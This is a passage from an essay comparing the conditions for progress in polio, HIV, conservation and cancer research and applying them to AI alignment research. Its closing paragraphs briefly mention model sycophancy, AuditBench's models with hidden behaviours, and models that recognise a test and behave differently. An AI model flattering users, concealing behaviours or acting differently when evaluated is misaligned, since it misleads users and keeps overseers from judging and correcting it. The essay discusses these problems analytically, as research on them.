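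Polio and HIV research make the most useful comparison because their purposes were so similar. Polio researchers didn't need a full theory of immunity because they could compare candidate vaccines in animals and then count cases in children. HIV researchers had trouble with both steps, and neither money nor a shared purpose made up for this.

The conditions can partly replace one another. Conservation biologists cannot test reserve sizes by letting species go extinct, so they depend more heavily on genetics and ecology. When doctors can quickly see whether patients recover, they need less theory to choose between treatments. But feedback has to be fast and detailed enough to affect the next decision. The national cancer death rate measured exactly what the public cared about, yet a biologist could not have used it to choose an experiment.

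These histories cannot prove that the three conditions are sufficient. People remember these histories partly because of how they turned out. The conditions are also not independent, since a mature science makes it easier to design good tests.

Alignment researchers only partly meet the conditions. They get quick feedback on problems that current models already have, such as sycophancy, and they can repeat an experiment on a model far more easily than Sabin could on a monkey. They have some standardised tests, including AuditBench's collection of models with hidden behaviours, but a model may recognise a test and behave differently, a problem Sabin didn't have with monkeys. They can borrow from statistics and neuroscience, though neither yet provides a mature theory of how large neural networks learn. Their greatest disadvantage is that they can't use trial and error on the catastrophe they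 want to prevent. Its absence so far doesn't show which precautions work, and if it happened, there might be no second attempt. A conservation biologist who loses one population may still learn how to save another, but alignment researchers can learn only from lesser failures and proxy tasks.
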